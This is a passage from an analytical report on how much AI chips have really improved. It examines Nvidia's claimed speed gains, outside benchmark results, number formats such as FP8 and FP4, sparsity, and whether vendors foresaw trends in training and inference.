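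**Peak and delivered speed.** Peak speed is how fast a chip would run if its arithmetic circuits never waited for data. MLPerf, a set of standard tests that vendors run under shared rules, measures delivered speed. Dally (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, reported in the talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* that the H100 trained models up to 6.7 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, had in its first MLPerf results two and a half years earlier. Over that time, better software alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster. If both maxima come from the same test, the new chip contributed a factor of about 2.7, slightly more than software did and a little less than the 3.2-fold rise in peak speed.

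### The thousandfold decade

Nvidia's best-known multiplier is a 1,000-fold gain in the inference speed of a single chip over ten years. Dally showed that speed rising from about 4 trillion operations a second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. He attributed a factor of 16 to number format, 12.5 to complex instructions, 2.5 to manufacturing and 2 to sparsity, which multiply to exactly 1,000.

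The factor of 16 comes from shrinking numbers from 32 bits to 8. To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, and Dally counts each halving as a factor of four. His slides support this with energy figures for a single multiplication, which takes 3.7 picojoules with 32-bit floating-point numbers, 1.1 with 16-bit ones and 0.2 with 8-bit integers. An H100 is only twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, however, so users see a smaller gain.

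Complex instructions reduce the overhead per operation. Fetching and decoding one instruction takes about 30 picojoules, while the single multiply-and-add it used to trigger took 1.5. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that performs 64 of them at once, using 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead. This cuts the energy per multiply-and-add from 31.5 to about 2.2 picojoules, a factor of 14, which is close to Dally's 12.5.

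These two factors depend on each other. On the older chips, almost all the energy went to overhead, which smaller numbers don't reduce, so shrinking the numbers helped only after the new instructions had spread the overhead over more operations. The credit each factor gets therefore depends on which is counted first.

Dally measured the gain from manufacturing in performance per watt. In a talk transcribed in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he said that the process names, which went from 28 nanometres down to 4, would suggest about a sevenfold gain, but that the real gain was threefold because the names are "a little bit made up". Doubling every two years, as in Moore's 1975 forecast, would have given a 64-fold gain over the same 12 years.

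The factor for sparsity is the weakest. Slides from Dally's 2021 talk at MLSys, a machine-learning conference, list the A100 at 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second for dense computation and 1,248 trillion for sparse. His chart of progress uses the sparse figure for both the A100 and the H100.

By November 2024 the claimed gain had grown to 5,000 times in 12 years. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) raised the number format factor to 32, to include FP4, and the manufacturing factor to 3. He also added a factor of 2 for die size because Blackwell puts two dies in one package, though he admitted in the later talk that "we kind of cheated a little bit" there. Together, the factors now multiply to 4,800.

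Dally put the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250 times, a quarter of the gain in speed, so the newest package must draw about four times as much power as the K20X. Doubling the silicon accounts for a factor of two. The other factor of two is not on his list, so it must be included in factors that he explains as energy savings.

Without sparsity, and with the newer chips running in FP16, the thousandfold gain shrinks to about 250-fold. (The K20X stays in its 32-bit format because it had no faster one.) The 5,000-fold gain shrinks to about 630-fold per package, or 320-fold per die. Smaller formats help anyone whose models work well in them, but the formats cannot keep shrinking. Three halvings took Nvidia from 32 bits to 4, and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues also think such gains cannot plausibly continue, and estimate that mixing formats in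 comparisons nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

### What outside tests have measured

SemiAnalysis runs an open-source benchmark called InferenceX, which Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) describe in *InferenceX v2* as continuous testing across hundreds of chips. A chip that processes many users' requests together produces more tokens in total, but each user waits longer for an answer. InferenceX measures this trade-off as a curve of total output at each speed a user might see.

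Huang's 25-fold and 40-fold claims for Blackwell held up on this test. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA* (2026) reports that InferenceX data in February 2026 showed Blackwell Ultra producing up to 50 times as much output per megawatt as Hopper, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. Blackwell Ultra is faster than the Blackwell that Huang described, and Nvidia had another year to tune its software. Still, much of what had looked like hype proved achievable, at least at the most favourable point on the curve.

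The choice of point matters even more for Rubin. In July 2026 CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, announced that Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's data with their own tests of Blackwell and found that the tenfold gain depended on comparing Rubin with Blackwell running software from a year earlier. A month later Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* raised the claimed gain to as much as 30 times.

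| Rubin compared with | Tokens a second for each user | Rubin's gain per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra, July 2026 | up to 100 | about 2 |
| Blackwell Ultra, July 2026 | 200 | about 4 |
| Blackwell Ultra, July 2026 | 300 | 5.4 |
| Blackwell on 2025 software | 150 | about 10 |
| Blackwell Ultra, on recorded coding sessions | Nvidia's best case | up to 30 |

Blackwell Ultra can barely serve anyone at 300 tokens a second, which inflates Rubin's advantage over it, and cannot serve anyone at 350. Ibarra and colleagues describe 150 tokens a second as about 50 percent faster than the "fast mode" that AI companies now sell. Even fast mode therefore runs at roughly 100 tokens a second, where Rubin's advantage over a current Blackwell Ultra is about a factor of two.

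Rubin may improve on these figures, because CoreWeave used a pre-production machine with immature software, and the test model, DeepSeek R1, was too old and small to benefit fully from Rubin's faster memory. Nvidia's 30-fold figure comes from AgentX, a newer SemiAnalysis test that Nvidia describes as replaying production-style coding sessions. Each step of a session adds to the text the model must hold in memory, so Rubin should do well on this test. But Nvidia ran the test itself, and IT Brief New Zealand reported that the early results were still awaiting review. SemiAnalysis had not verified CoreWeave's measurements either.

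The advantage is smaller once cost is included. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour, against $2.36 for Blackwell Ultra and $1.84 for the original Blackwell. At up to 100 tokens a second, Rubin's tokens cost about two-thirds as much as the original Blackwell's, and at 200 about a third as much. Short benchmarks also leave out breakdowns. Lockwood notes that hastily loading a server tray into a Blackwell cabinet can bend a pin and put the whole cabinet out of service.

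AMD also chooses which tests to advertise. Ibarra and colleagues complain that in the summer of 2026 AMD was still promoting its MI455X with results on GPT-OSS 120B, a model they consider out of date.

### Speed per dollar over the long run

Del Sozzo and colleagues avoid most of these problems by comparing peak dense speeds in fixed number formats. They collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released since the mid-2000s and fitted growth rates to each year's best GPU. The ten-year gains below are calculated from those rates, and the gain in speed per dollar combines their rates for speed and launch price.

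| Measure | Growth per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in FP16 | 69% | 187 times |
| Speed per watt | 55% | 82 times |
| Speed per dollar of launch price | about 37% | about 24 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 30% | 13 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 5.6% | 1.7 times |

The figures for recent chips are rough because launch prices are hard to find and Nvidia now publishes less detail, so the researchers had to infer some specifications. Peak speed also overstates the performance of a chip whose memory cannot keep up. Inference depends heavily on memory speed, so memory bandwidth per dollar may be a better guide to the cost of running a model, and it has hardly improved.

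A forecaster who hears that chips became a thousand times faster in a decade and assumes a dollar buys a thousand times as much computing would overestimate the gain about 40-fold for arithmetic in a fixed number format. The error would be smaller for models that run well in FP8 or FP4.

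## Did the features built into AI chips foretell how models are trained?

Chip designers choose which kinds of arithmetic to speed up years before anyone trains a model on the chip, so every new feature is a bet on how developers will work. The table lists five such features that Nvidia has introduced since 2017. Four of them appeared in a large published training run, each about two years after Nvidia announced the chip. Developers of large models have barely used the fifth, sparsity.

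| Feature | Announced | Early large training run | Gap | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix units for 16-bit numbers | V100, May 2017 | Nvidia's Megatron-LM, September 2019 | 28 months | Universal, but mostly in a different 16-bit format |
| Sparsity | A100, May 2020 | None known | | Little used |
| FP8 | H100, March 2022 | Inflection-2, November 2023 | 20 months | Common |
| FP4 | Blackwell, March 2024 | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, April 2026 | 25 months | Nvidia trains its own models this way |
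| Cabinet of 72 linked GPUs | Blackwell, March 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 21 months | Nvidia's main product |

The gaps are rough because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose the number formats they use, and an unpublished run may have come earlier. Nvidia did two of the four runs itself, and it has a reason to show that its features work.

### Sixteen bits

Training repeats two passes over the data. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions. In the backward pass, the software calculates a gradient for each parameter, a number used to decide which way and how far to adjust it. Both passes consist mostly of matrix multiplication, and the V100 had new circuits, called tensor cores, that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. Every later generation has kept them. On the H100, the tensor cores have more than seven times the peak 16-bit speed of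 the ordinary cores (Lee, Bae and colleagues, *To FP8 and Back Again*, 2024).

Nvidia was less successful in its choice of number format. A floating-point format has exponent bits, which set the range of values it can represent, and mantissa bits, which set its precision. The V100's format, FP16, has five exponent bits. Many gradients are too small for it and become zero, so developers multiplied the model's error by a large constant before the backward pass and divided the gradients by it afterwards. Google's accelerators, called TPUs, used BF16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and fewer mantissa bits. Lee and colleagues write that teams training language models found FP16 much less stable than BF16, even with workarounds. Nvidia added BF16 to the A100 in 2020, and it became the standard.

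Even BF16 can make training less reliable. Lee and colleagues trained a small model repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. In BF16, 18 of 188 runs diverged, meaning that the model's error shot up and training failed. None of the 70 runs in a format with three more mantissa bits diverged. A failed run wastes all the computing done since the model was last saved, so a faster format can end up using more computing time overall.

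### FP8

Researchers had been publishing on 8-bit training since at least 2018, and in 2022 Nvidia, Arm and Intel proposed a shared FP8 format for it. The H100 was Nvidia's first chip with FP8 tensor cores. Inflection AI reported training *Inflection-2* on 5,000 H100s in FP8, using about 10^25 operations. It was among the largest training runs any company had described at the time.

Most developers did not train in FP8 at first. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, in BF16. The first prominent open model to use FP8 was DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) write in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that no open-source large model had used FP8 in training before it.

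Two limitations of Hopper chips had made FP8 training hard. When a Hopper tensor core adds up a group of products, it keeps only 13 bits of each fraction, so small contributions disappear. The chip also has no hardware for giving different parts of a matrix their own scale, which FP8 needs because it covers a narrow range. DeepSeek's engineers wrote code to work around both problems, keeping a separate scale for every 128 values or so and moving the running total into 32-bit numbers after every four instructions. In trials on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy against BF16 stayed below 0.25 percent. Lee and colleagues took the need for custom code as confirmation that earlier FP8 methods had not been economical.

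On paper, the H100 is twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16. Nvidia's guide to FP8 training with its NeMo software reports measured speedups of 1.30 times for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.53 times for a 405-billion-parameter one. Lockwood's notes on *Low precision training* cite an Nvidia estimate of a 38 percent gain for DeepSeek's code. A forecaster who counted H100s at their full FP8 speed would have overstated training capacity twofold for developers who stayed with BF16, and by roughly a third to a half for those who switched.

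Accounts differ on how common FP8 training had become by September 2025. That month *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by Nvidia's researchers, called it "widely adopted", while *InfiR2* (2025), which presents a rival FP8 method, still described BF16 as the de facto standard. Both research teams had something to gain from their descriptions. Smaller companies had begun to switch, including the translation company DeepL, which moved from BF16 to FP8 on a cluster of 544 H100s.

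### Where 4-bit training stands

An FP4 number on Blackwell can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, makes this usable by giving every block of 16 numbers its own scale. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, the scale is 0.02, so that 0.12 is stored as 6. A value of 0.045 becomes 2.25, which rounds to 2 and is read back as 0.04. A value of 0.004 becomes 0.2, which rounds to 0.

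Nvidia did not predict that developers would train in NVFP4, its 4-bit format. Its March 2025 roadmap lists an FP4 speed labelled "inference" and an FP8 speed labelled "training" for every system up to Rubin Ultra in 2027. Six months later, Nvidia researchers published a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4. It scored 62.58 percent on a hard general-knowledge test, against 62.62 percent for a copy trained in FP8, though it did somewhat worse at coding. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the researchers had simulated the format on 16-bit circuits, so the run showed that the method was accurate but did not test its speed.

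By the time Rubin launched in January 2026, Nvidia was quoting 35 petaflops for training (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists that as the NVFP4 figure and gives 17.5 petaflops for FP8. If developers do train in FP4, a forecaster who relied on the 2025 roadmap would have been right about the chip but underestimated its training speed by half.

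The best evidence so far that chip features can foretell how models are trained comes from Nvidia. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model that Nvidia trained in NVFP4 from start to finish. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger one, with 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text, and calls it the largest demonstration of stable NVFP4 training to date. To check how NVFP4 affected accuracy, the researchers took saved copies of Ultra from three points in training and continued training each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. Training loss, a measure of prediction error, differed by less than 0.4 percent on average. Training a second model in BF16 from the beginning would have been a stronger test, but enormously expensive.

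Nvidia's recipe uses FP4 for most of the model and keeps the last 15 percent of its layers in higher precision. It also rounds gradients up or down at random, with odds that make the errors average out, and mixes groups of numbers together so that one extreme value doesn't spoil a block. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several recipes on models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. The best recipe finished within 1.2 percent of BF16's training loss on the smaller model and 0.81 percent on the larger. With every layer in FP4, the smaller model diverged after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weak recipes often looked better at first, so a short trial can pick the wrong one. The team, which included Nvidia researchers, concluded that there was "still no definitive solution".

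Other developers are using FP4 more cautiously. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, stores most of its parameters in FP4 and most of the rest in FP8 (*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, 2026). DeepSeek simulated FP4 rounding during training so that the finished model would tolerate it. Storing parameters in FP4 saves memory when the model runs, but simulating the rounding does not by itself speed up training. Researchers working on 4-bit formats for Huawei's Ascend chips had tested them only in emulation by April 2026, according to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026).

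The speed gain is again smaller than the peak figures. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that pretraining a 405-billion-parameter model in 4-bit is about 1.9 times as fast as in FP8, compared with a peak gain of three times for inference. It states that the inference comparison used the same hardware but does not say whether the training comparison did.

### Sparsity

Nvidia introduced the zero-skipping mode behind its sparse speed figures with the A100 in 2020. Randomly scattered zeros are hard to exploit because the chip processes numbers in fixed-size blocks. Nvidia therefore requires two of every four numbers to be zero, a pattern known as 2:4 sparsity, and the chip stores the other two numbers with their positions.

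Sparsity did not make training cheaper. *Learning N:M Fine-grained Structured Sparse Neural Networks From Scratch* (2021) describes Nvidia's recipe, in which the developer trains the full model, deletes the two smallest of every four parameters, and then trains the model again. On the A100, Nvidia's software supported sparse parameters only for inference. A company that had spent tens of millions of dollars on a model would have had to spend much of that again to make it run faster this way.

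Sparsity also had to compete with Nvidia's other features. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, compared two ways of doubling speed, adding sparsity and moving to the next lower number format, on two 8-billion-parameter models and three generations of GPU. Sparse FP16 and ordinary FP8 have the same nominal speed, but sparse FP16 had 5 to 16 times the error, and on the H100 it ran matrix multiplications at about three-quarters of FP8's speed. Sparsity also saves less memory than it seems to. Keeping half of a set of 8-bit numbers takes an average of 4 bits per original number, and recording their positions takes another bit, so sparse 8-bit numbers take as much memory as ordinary 5-bit ones.

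Sparsity helps once a chip has no lower-precision format to move to. On the H100, whose lowest-precision format is FP8, a sparse model retrained on 13 billion tokens processed its input 27 percent faster than the ordinary FP8 version and did equally well on school mathematics. Blackwell then added FP4 with a different sparse pattern, so a developer who had retrained a model for the H100 would have had to retrain it for the new pattern. In 2026 vLLM and LLM Compressor, two of the most widely used open-source tools for running compressed models, dropped support for 2:4 sparsity because few people used it.

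Nvidia has since found another use for the circuits. In attention, the step in which a model weighs earlier tokens against the current one, the chip calculates a score for every pair of tokens. Rubin can discard half of these scores as it goes, without any retraining, according to Nvidia's description of the chip's design. Rubin's headline figure of 50 petaflops depends on sparsity. In Qin's tests, a similar method sometimes helped models retrieve facts from long documents, but it never improved their mathematical reasoning and sometimes harmed it. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Nvidia presented sparsity as useful for both training and inference, according to ServeTheHome. Rubin began shipping only in August, so the claim about training is largely untested.

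### Linked racks and mixture-of-experts models

Nvidia's fifth bet was that developers would want many GPUs to work as one. A mixture-of-experts model is the clearest reason to want this. It contains hundreds of smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token.

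Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic but add network traffic, because every token has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and back. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much this limits DeepSeek-V3's speed when it answers a user. With GPUs connected by an ordinary data-centre network at 50 gigabytes a second, each of the model's 61 layers spends about 0.24 milliseconds on communication and the work that overlaps with it, or about 15 milliseconds per token. That limits the model to about 67 tokens a second. In a 72-GPU Blackwell cabinet, the links carry 900 gigabytes a second, and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens a second. The calculation simply scales the limit by the 18-fold difference in link speed, and the researchers stress that they had not tested the result.

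Nvidia's racks of linked GPUs run mixture-of-experts models faster, but developers were already building these models before the racks came out. In 2021, Google published one with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on TPUs, which it had been linking in large groups for years. DeepSeek trained V3 on servers that each linked only eight GPUs.

DeepSeek's engineers have also questioned how much more link speed vendors should add. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that sends tokens to their experts in small waves, so that each GPU calculates while the next wave is in transit. Communication then adds no time as long as the chip has at least one gigabyte a second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations a second. The report advises hardware makers that link speed beyond that point brings diminishing returns. By this rule, a Blackwell chip running at its FP8 peak needs about 810 gigabytes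 a second, and it has 900 in each direction. Rubin would need about 2,850 and has 1,800. Nvidia therefore has a reason to keep improving its links, although real workloads run well below peak and so need less.

### Chips that bet on a different future

Graphcore, a British start-up founded in 2016, expected AI models to become irregular, with many small calculations that each needed different instructions. Its 2020 chip had 1,472 independent cores and held its working data in 900 megabytes of very fast on-chip memory. Language models instead came to rely on huge, regular matrix multiplications. GPT-3, which OpenAI published that year, had 175 billion parameters, or 350 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Holding them would have taken the on-chip memory of about 390 Graphcore chips, but only nine A100s. Graphcore's systems could add slower memory outside the chip, but that gave up much of the design's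 advantage. Investors valued the company at about $2.8 billion in December 2020. SoftBank bought it in July 2024, reportedly for less than the roughly $700 million it had raised.

Nervana, a start-up that Intel bought in 2016, bet on Flexpoint, a number format in which all the numbers in a matrix shared one exponent. This made the circuits simpler. Intel later switched Nervana's training chip to BF16 and abandoned the line in early 2020. The underlying idea survives in Blackwell's FP8 and FP4 formats, where numbers share a scale in blocks of 16 or 32 rather than across a whole matrix.

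Some makers of unusual chips found a market they had not initially emphasized. Cerebras first promoted its wafer-sized chip for training, but has since won much of its business by running trained models very quickly.

### Foresight, steering and copying

A chip feature and a training method can match because the vendor predicted the method, because the chip made the method attractive, or because the vendor's customers were already using it. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, emphasizes the second explanation. She uses the term for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that as chips become more specialized, pursuing ideas that do not fit them becomes more expensive. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to language models, warning that chips optimized for transformers, the design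 behind nearly all current models, may lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it.

Number formats fit Hooker's account well. Lee and colleagues point out that smaller formats have no intrinsic benefit in training, so developers use FP8 only because chips run it faster. By building FP8 circuits, Nvidia gave developers the reason to use the format, much as the industry's belief in Moore's law helped sustain it. Nvidia still had to predict that somebody would make 8-bit training accurate enough, and its own researchers worked on that.

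Foresight is better shown when developers adopt a method on chips that lack the feature for it. Blackwell, announced in March 2024, has circuits that give each small block of numbers its own scale. Nine months later, DeepSeek published its FP8 method, which did almost the same thing in software on Hopper-generation chips but was considerably slower as a result. Zhao and colleagues then asked hardware makers to build in this feature, and noted that Blackwell already had it. Nvidia does not deserve all the credit, since an industry group had published block-scaled formats in 2023.

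A limit on the chips clearly shaped the design of the same model, DeepSeek-V3. To comply with US export rules, Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between GPUs in the H800 from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek-V3's designers responded by dividing its 256 experts into eight groups, placing each group on one server, and letting each token use experts from at most four groups.

Nvidia copied the BF16 number format from Google, which had been training models in it on TPUs for about three years when Nvidia added it to the A100 in May 2020. By then a forecaster could learn more about training formats from Google's papers than from Nvidia's roadmap.

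Research also influences hardware. *Minimum Variance Unbiased N:M Sparsity for the Neural Gradients* (2022) observes that algorithms often appear before any chip can run them efficiently, as happened with FP8. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write algorithms for coming hardware, partly to create a market for it, and names sparsity as one opportunity. Researchers wrote many sparsity algorithms, and Nvidia has included circuits for sparsity in every data-centre generation since 2020. Developers still preferred lower precision, so hardware support was evidently not enough to get sparsity widely adopted.

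Yet the kind of sparsity that succeeded supports Hooker's argument. A mixture-of-experts model skips most of its parameters for each token, but each expert it uses is an ordinary full matrix, which tensor cores handle at full speed. Methods that scatter zeros irregularly through a matrix may save as much arithmetic in theory, but GPUs run them inefficiently. It is hard to know how good those methods could have been, since few developers will spend a frontier model's budget on a design that no available chip runs well.

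## Did vendors foresee how models would be run?

Vendors were right that AI companies would devote more of their computing to inference, but they began saying so years before it was true of the largest developers. Nvidia seems to have started talking about models that compute longer before answering only after OpenAI released one. Nvidia also designed a chip for one phase of inference, then dropped it from its roadmap within about six months.

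### An old claim

In September 2018 Nvidia predicted that inference would become a $20 billion market within five years. Two months later Amazon said that inference could make up as much as 90 percent of the computing costs of a machine-learning application. Both companies had new inference products to sell. Amazon's figure fit customers who trained modest models occasionally and ran them all day. Developers such as OpenAI then began spending heavily on training, so inference was a much smaller share of their computing costs.

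In February 2024 Kress estimated that inference accounted for about 40 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue over the previous year. That can only have been a rough guess, because the same GPU can do both training and inference. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest.

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, announced an "inference inflection point" in June 2025. According to Fierce Sensors' *AMD's Su sees inference, agentic AI driving grand TAM for AI*, she expected inference to grow by more than 80 percent a year for the next few years and become the largest driver of AI computing, and she raised AMD's market estimate accordingly. She said AMD had "always believed" this.

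AMD's products give Su's view some support. In June 2023 the company had presented the MI300X, with 192 gigabytes of memory compared with 80 on Nvidia's H100, and Su showed it running a 40-billion-parameter model on a single chip. Designing that chip cost more than making a claim in a speech, so it is stronger evidence of what AMD expected. But AMD also had a commercial reason to promote inference, since moving a finished model to a new vendor's chips is easier than moving a training operation.

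Nvidia went further in March 2026. A slide in NVIDIA's *2026 Highlights* (2026) reads, "AI was defined by training. Now it is defined by inference," and Huang told the GTC audience that AI was "way past training".

### How AI companies divide their computing

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, and rest largely on press reports about company finances.

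| Company and year | Research and training | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 31% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | about $2.7 billion | about 40% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% |

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's inference spending indirectly, from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 percent, assuming that the other 60 percent of revenue paid for inference.

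OpenAI's inference spending seems to have grown much faster than Su's 80 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple that of 2025, so the 2025 budget was around $17 billion. Inference was about half of that, more than four times what OpenAI spent on inference in 2024, while spending on research and training about doubled. The vendors were right about the direction, but "way past training" was an exaggeration, at least for 2025, the latest full year on record. Inference spending that year had only caught up with training at OpenAI and was still behind it at Anthropic.

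Whether inference has overtaken training also depends on what counts as training. Most of the money in the second column pays for experiments. Epoch AI found that the final run, which produces the model a company releases, accounts for only a small fraction of the company's research and training budget. If "training" means only final runs, OpenAI was already spending more on inference in 2024.

The two jobs have also started to merge. Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026) transcribes an interview in which Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for large data centres, described how a developer trains a model to code. The half-trained model writes a program, an ordinary processor runs and scores it, and the score feeds the next round of training. Part of the training budget is therefore spent on inference, because the model must be run to write each program. A vendor can sell an "inference chip" for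 this work, so sales of such chips don't show how much the public is using AI.

Epoch AI's figures also miss some inference. Cloud companies run AI developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that computing on Microsoft's machines may fall outside OpenAI's total. The leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI, and nobody has published a comparable split for the rest. Much of that remainder may go to older kinds of inference, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

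Figures for 2026 show growth, but I found no reliable split between training and inference. OpenAI had about a billion users by September. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reports that weekly users of Codex, the company's coding agent, more than tripled in the first two months of the year to 1.6 million. It also reports that OpenAI had secured new inference computing from Nvidia, and that Nvidia was investing $30 billion in OpenAI. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

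Anthropic itself seems to have underestimated its needs. In the spring it limited use at peak hours, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much computing. By the third quarter it was paying for $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices, which it gave as the main reason its margin had fallen. A vendor that relied on its customers' plans would have made the same mistake.

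### Answers that take longer to compute

Reasoning models are a harder test of vendors' foresight because their intermediate steps increased the computing needed for each answer. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024 and reported that its results improved when it spent longer reasoning.

Huang had talked about inference before then. At GTC in March 2024 he presented Blackwell as up to 30 times as fast as Hopper at running very large models, and spoke at length about how hard it was to produce tokens quickly for many users. But the reason he gave was that models had grown to more than a trillion parameters. He seems to have started calling computation at answer time a "scaling law", a dependable gain from adding computing, only after o1. He used the term this way on Nvidia's earnings call in November 2024, citing o1, and again at the CES trade show in January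 2025. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps, so evidence of this gain appeared in research papers before Nvidia's keynotes.

Nvidia was better prepared for reasoning models in its hardware than in its speeches. These models need to write many tokens quickly, and the 72-GPU Blackwell cabinet, announced six months before o1, was good at that. Nvidia had designed the cabinet, which Huang called "a giant bet" in 2026, for models with trillions of parameters, and it happened to suit long answers as well. A forecaster could have inferred from the design that Nvidia expected customers to want fast inference, but not that models would soon write thousands of tokens before answering.

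In March 2025 Huang said that reasoning and agents required "easily 100 times" more computation than the industry had expected a year earlier. By his estimate, a reasoning model writes about ten times as many tokens and has to write them ten times as fast to keep the user from waiting longer. In his example, an ordinary model used fewer than 500 tokens to plan the seating at a wedding and got it wrong, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used more than 8,000 and got it right.

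The second factor of ten adds no arithmetic. It requires more machines only because a machine that works faster for each user can serve fewer users at once. Suppose a machine can serve 100 users at 20 tokens a second each, for a total of 2,000 tokens a second, but only one user at 200 tokens a second. Serving people ten times as fast cuts its total output to a tenth, so producing ten times as many tokens at that speed would take 100 times as many machines. If a newer machine can produce 1,000 tokens a second in total while giving each user 200, the same work takes only 20 times as many. Huang's hundredfold increase therefore depended on which hardware was used, and he was selling hardware that made the increase smaller.

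Software reduced the cost of inference further. Buck said that Nvidia's engineers made DeepSeek-style models run four times as fast on the same GPUs between October 2025 and January 2026, using 1.2 million GPU-hours of experiments. In July 2026, Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half* that OpenAI's engineers had found a way to halve their inference costs, while business customers were struggling with very large AI bills.

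In March 2026 Huang claimed that computation per task had grown 10,000-fold in two years. He did not break the figure down, but it might combine a factor of 100 for reasoning with another 100 for agents. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over the two years to December 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and that had to cover more users as well as longer answers. Greater efficiency can explain part of the difference, and some demand went unmet. Huang was right that answers would need much more computing, but his numbers were of little use for forecasting, and anyone who had used his factor to predict how many chips OpenAI would be using would have greatly overestimated the number.

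### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has a prefill phase, when the model processes the prompt, and a decode phase, when it generates the answer. The two phases strain different parts of a chip.

For example, a model with 100 billion parameters occupies 50 gigabytes in FP4. If it uses all of them for every token, each token needs about 200 billion operations. A Rubin chip can read about 22 terabytes a second from memory and do about 33 quadrillion FP4 operations a second without sparsity.

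| Task | Time to read the parameters from memory | Time for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Read a 10,000-token prompt | 2.3 milliseconds | 60 milliseconds |
| Write one token | 2.3 milliseconds | 0.006 milliseconds |

When the chip reads a prompt, it can load each parameter once and use it on all 10,000 tokens, so arithmetic takes most of the time. When it generates a response, it has to load all the parameters again for each token, and its arithmetic circuits sit idle more than 99 percent of the time. Serving many users together helps, because one pass through the parameters can produce a token for each of them. But the chip also has to load stored data about each user's earlier tokens, known as the KV cache, which grows with the length of the conversation.

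GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast but scarce and expensive. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, estimate that HBM has become the most expensive component of a Blackwell Ultra package. Most of its bandwidth goes unused during prefill. Running prefill and decode on the same chip also causes delays, since a long new prompt holds up other users' answers. Operators had therefore begun to send the two phases to separate groups of GPUs, and the obvious next step was to build a different chip for each.

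### Rubin CPX

In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill. It would have 128 gigabytes of the cheaper memory that Nvidia puts in gaming cards. Its memory bandwidth would be about a tenth of an ordinary Rubin's, but its arithmetic speed would be 60 percent as high. Nvidia aimed it at software that reads whole codebases and at video generation, where an hour of footage can take up to a million tokens.

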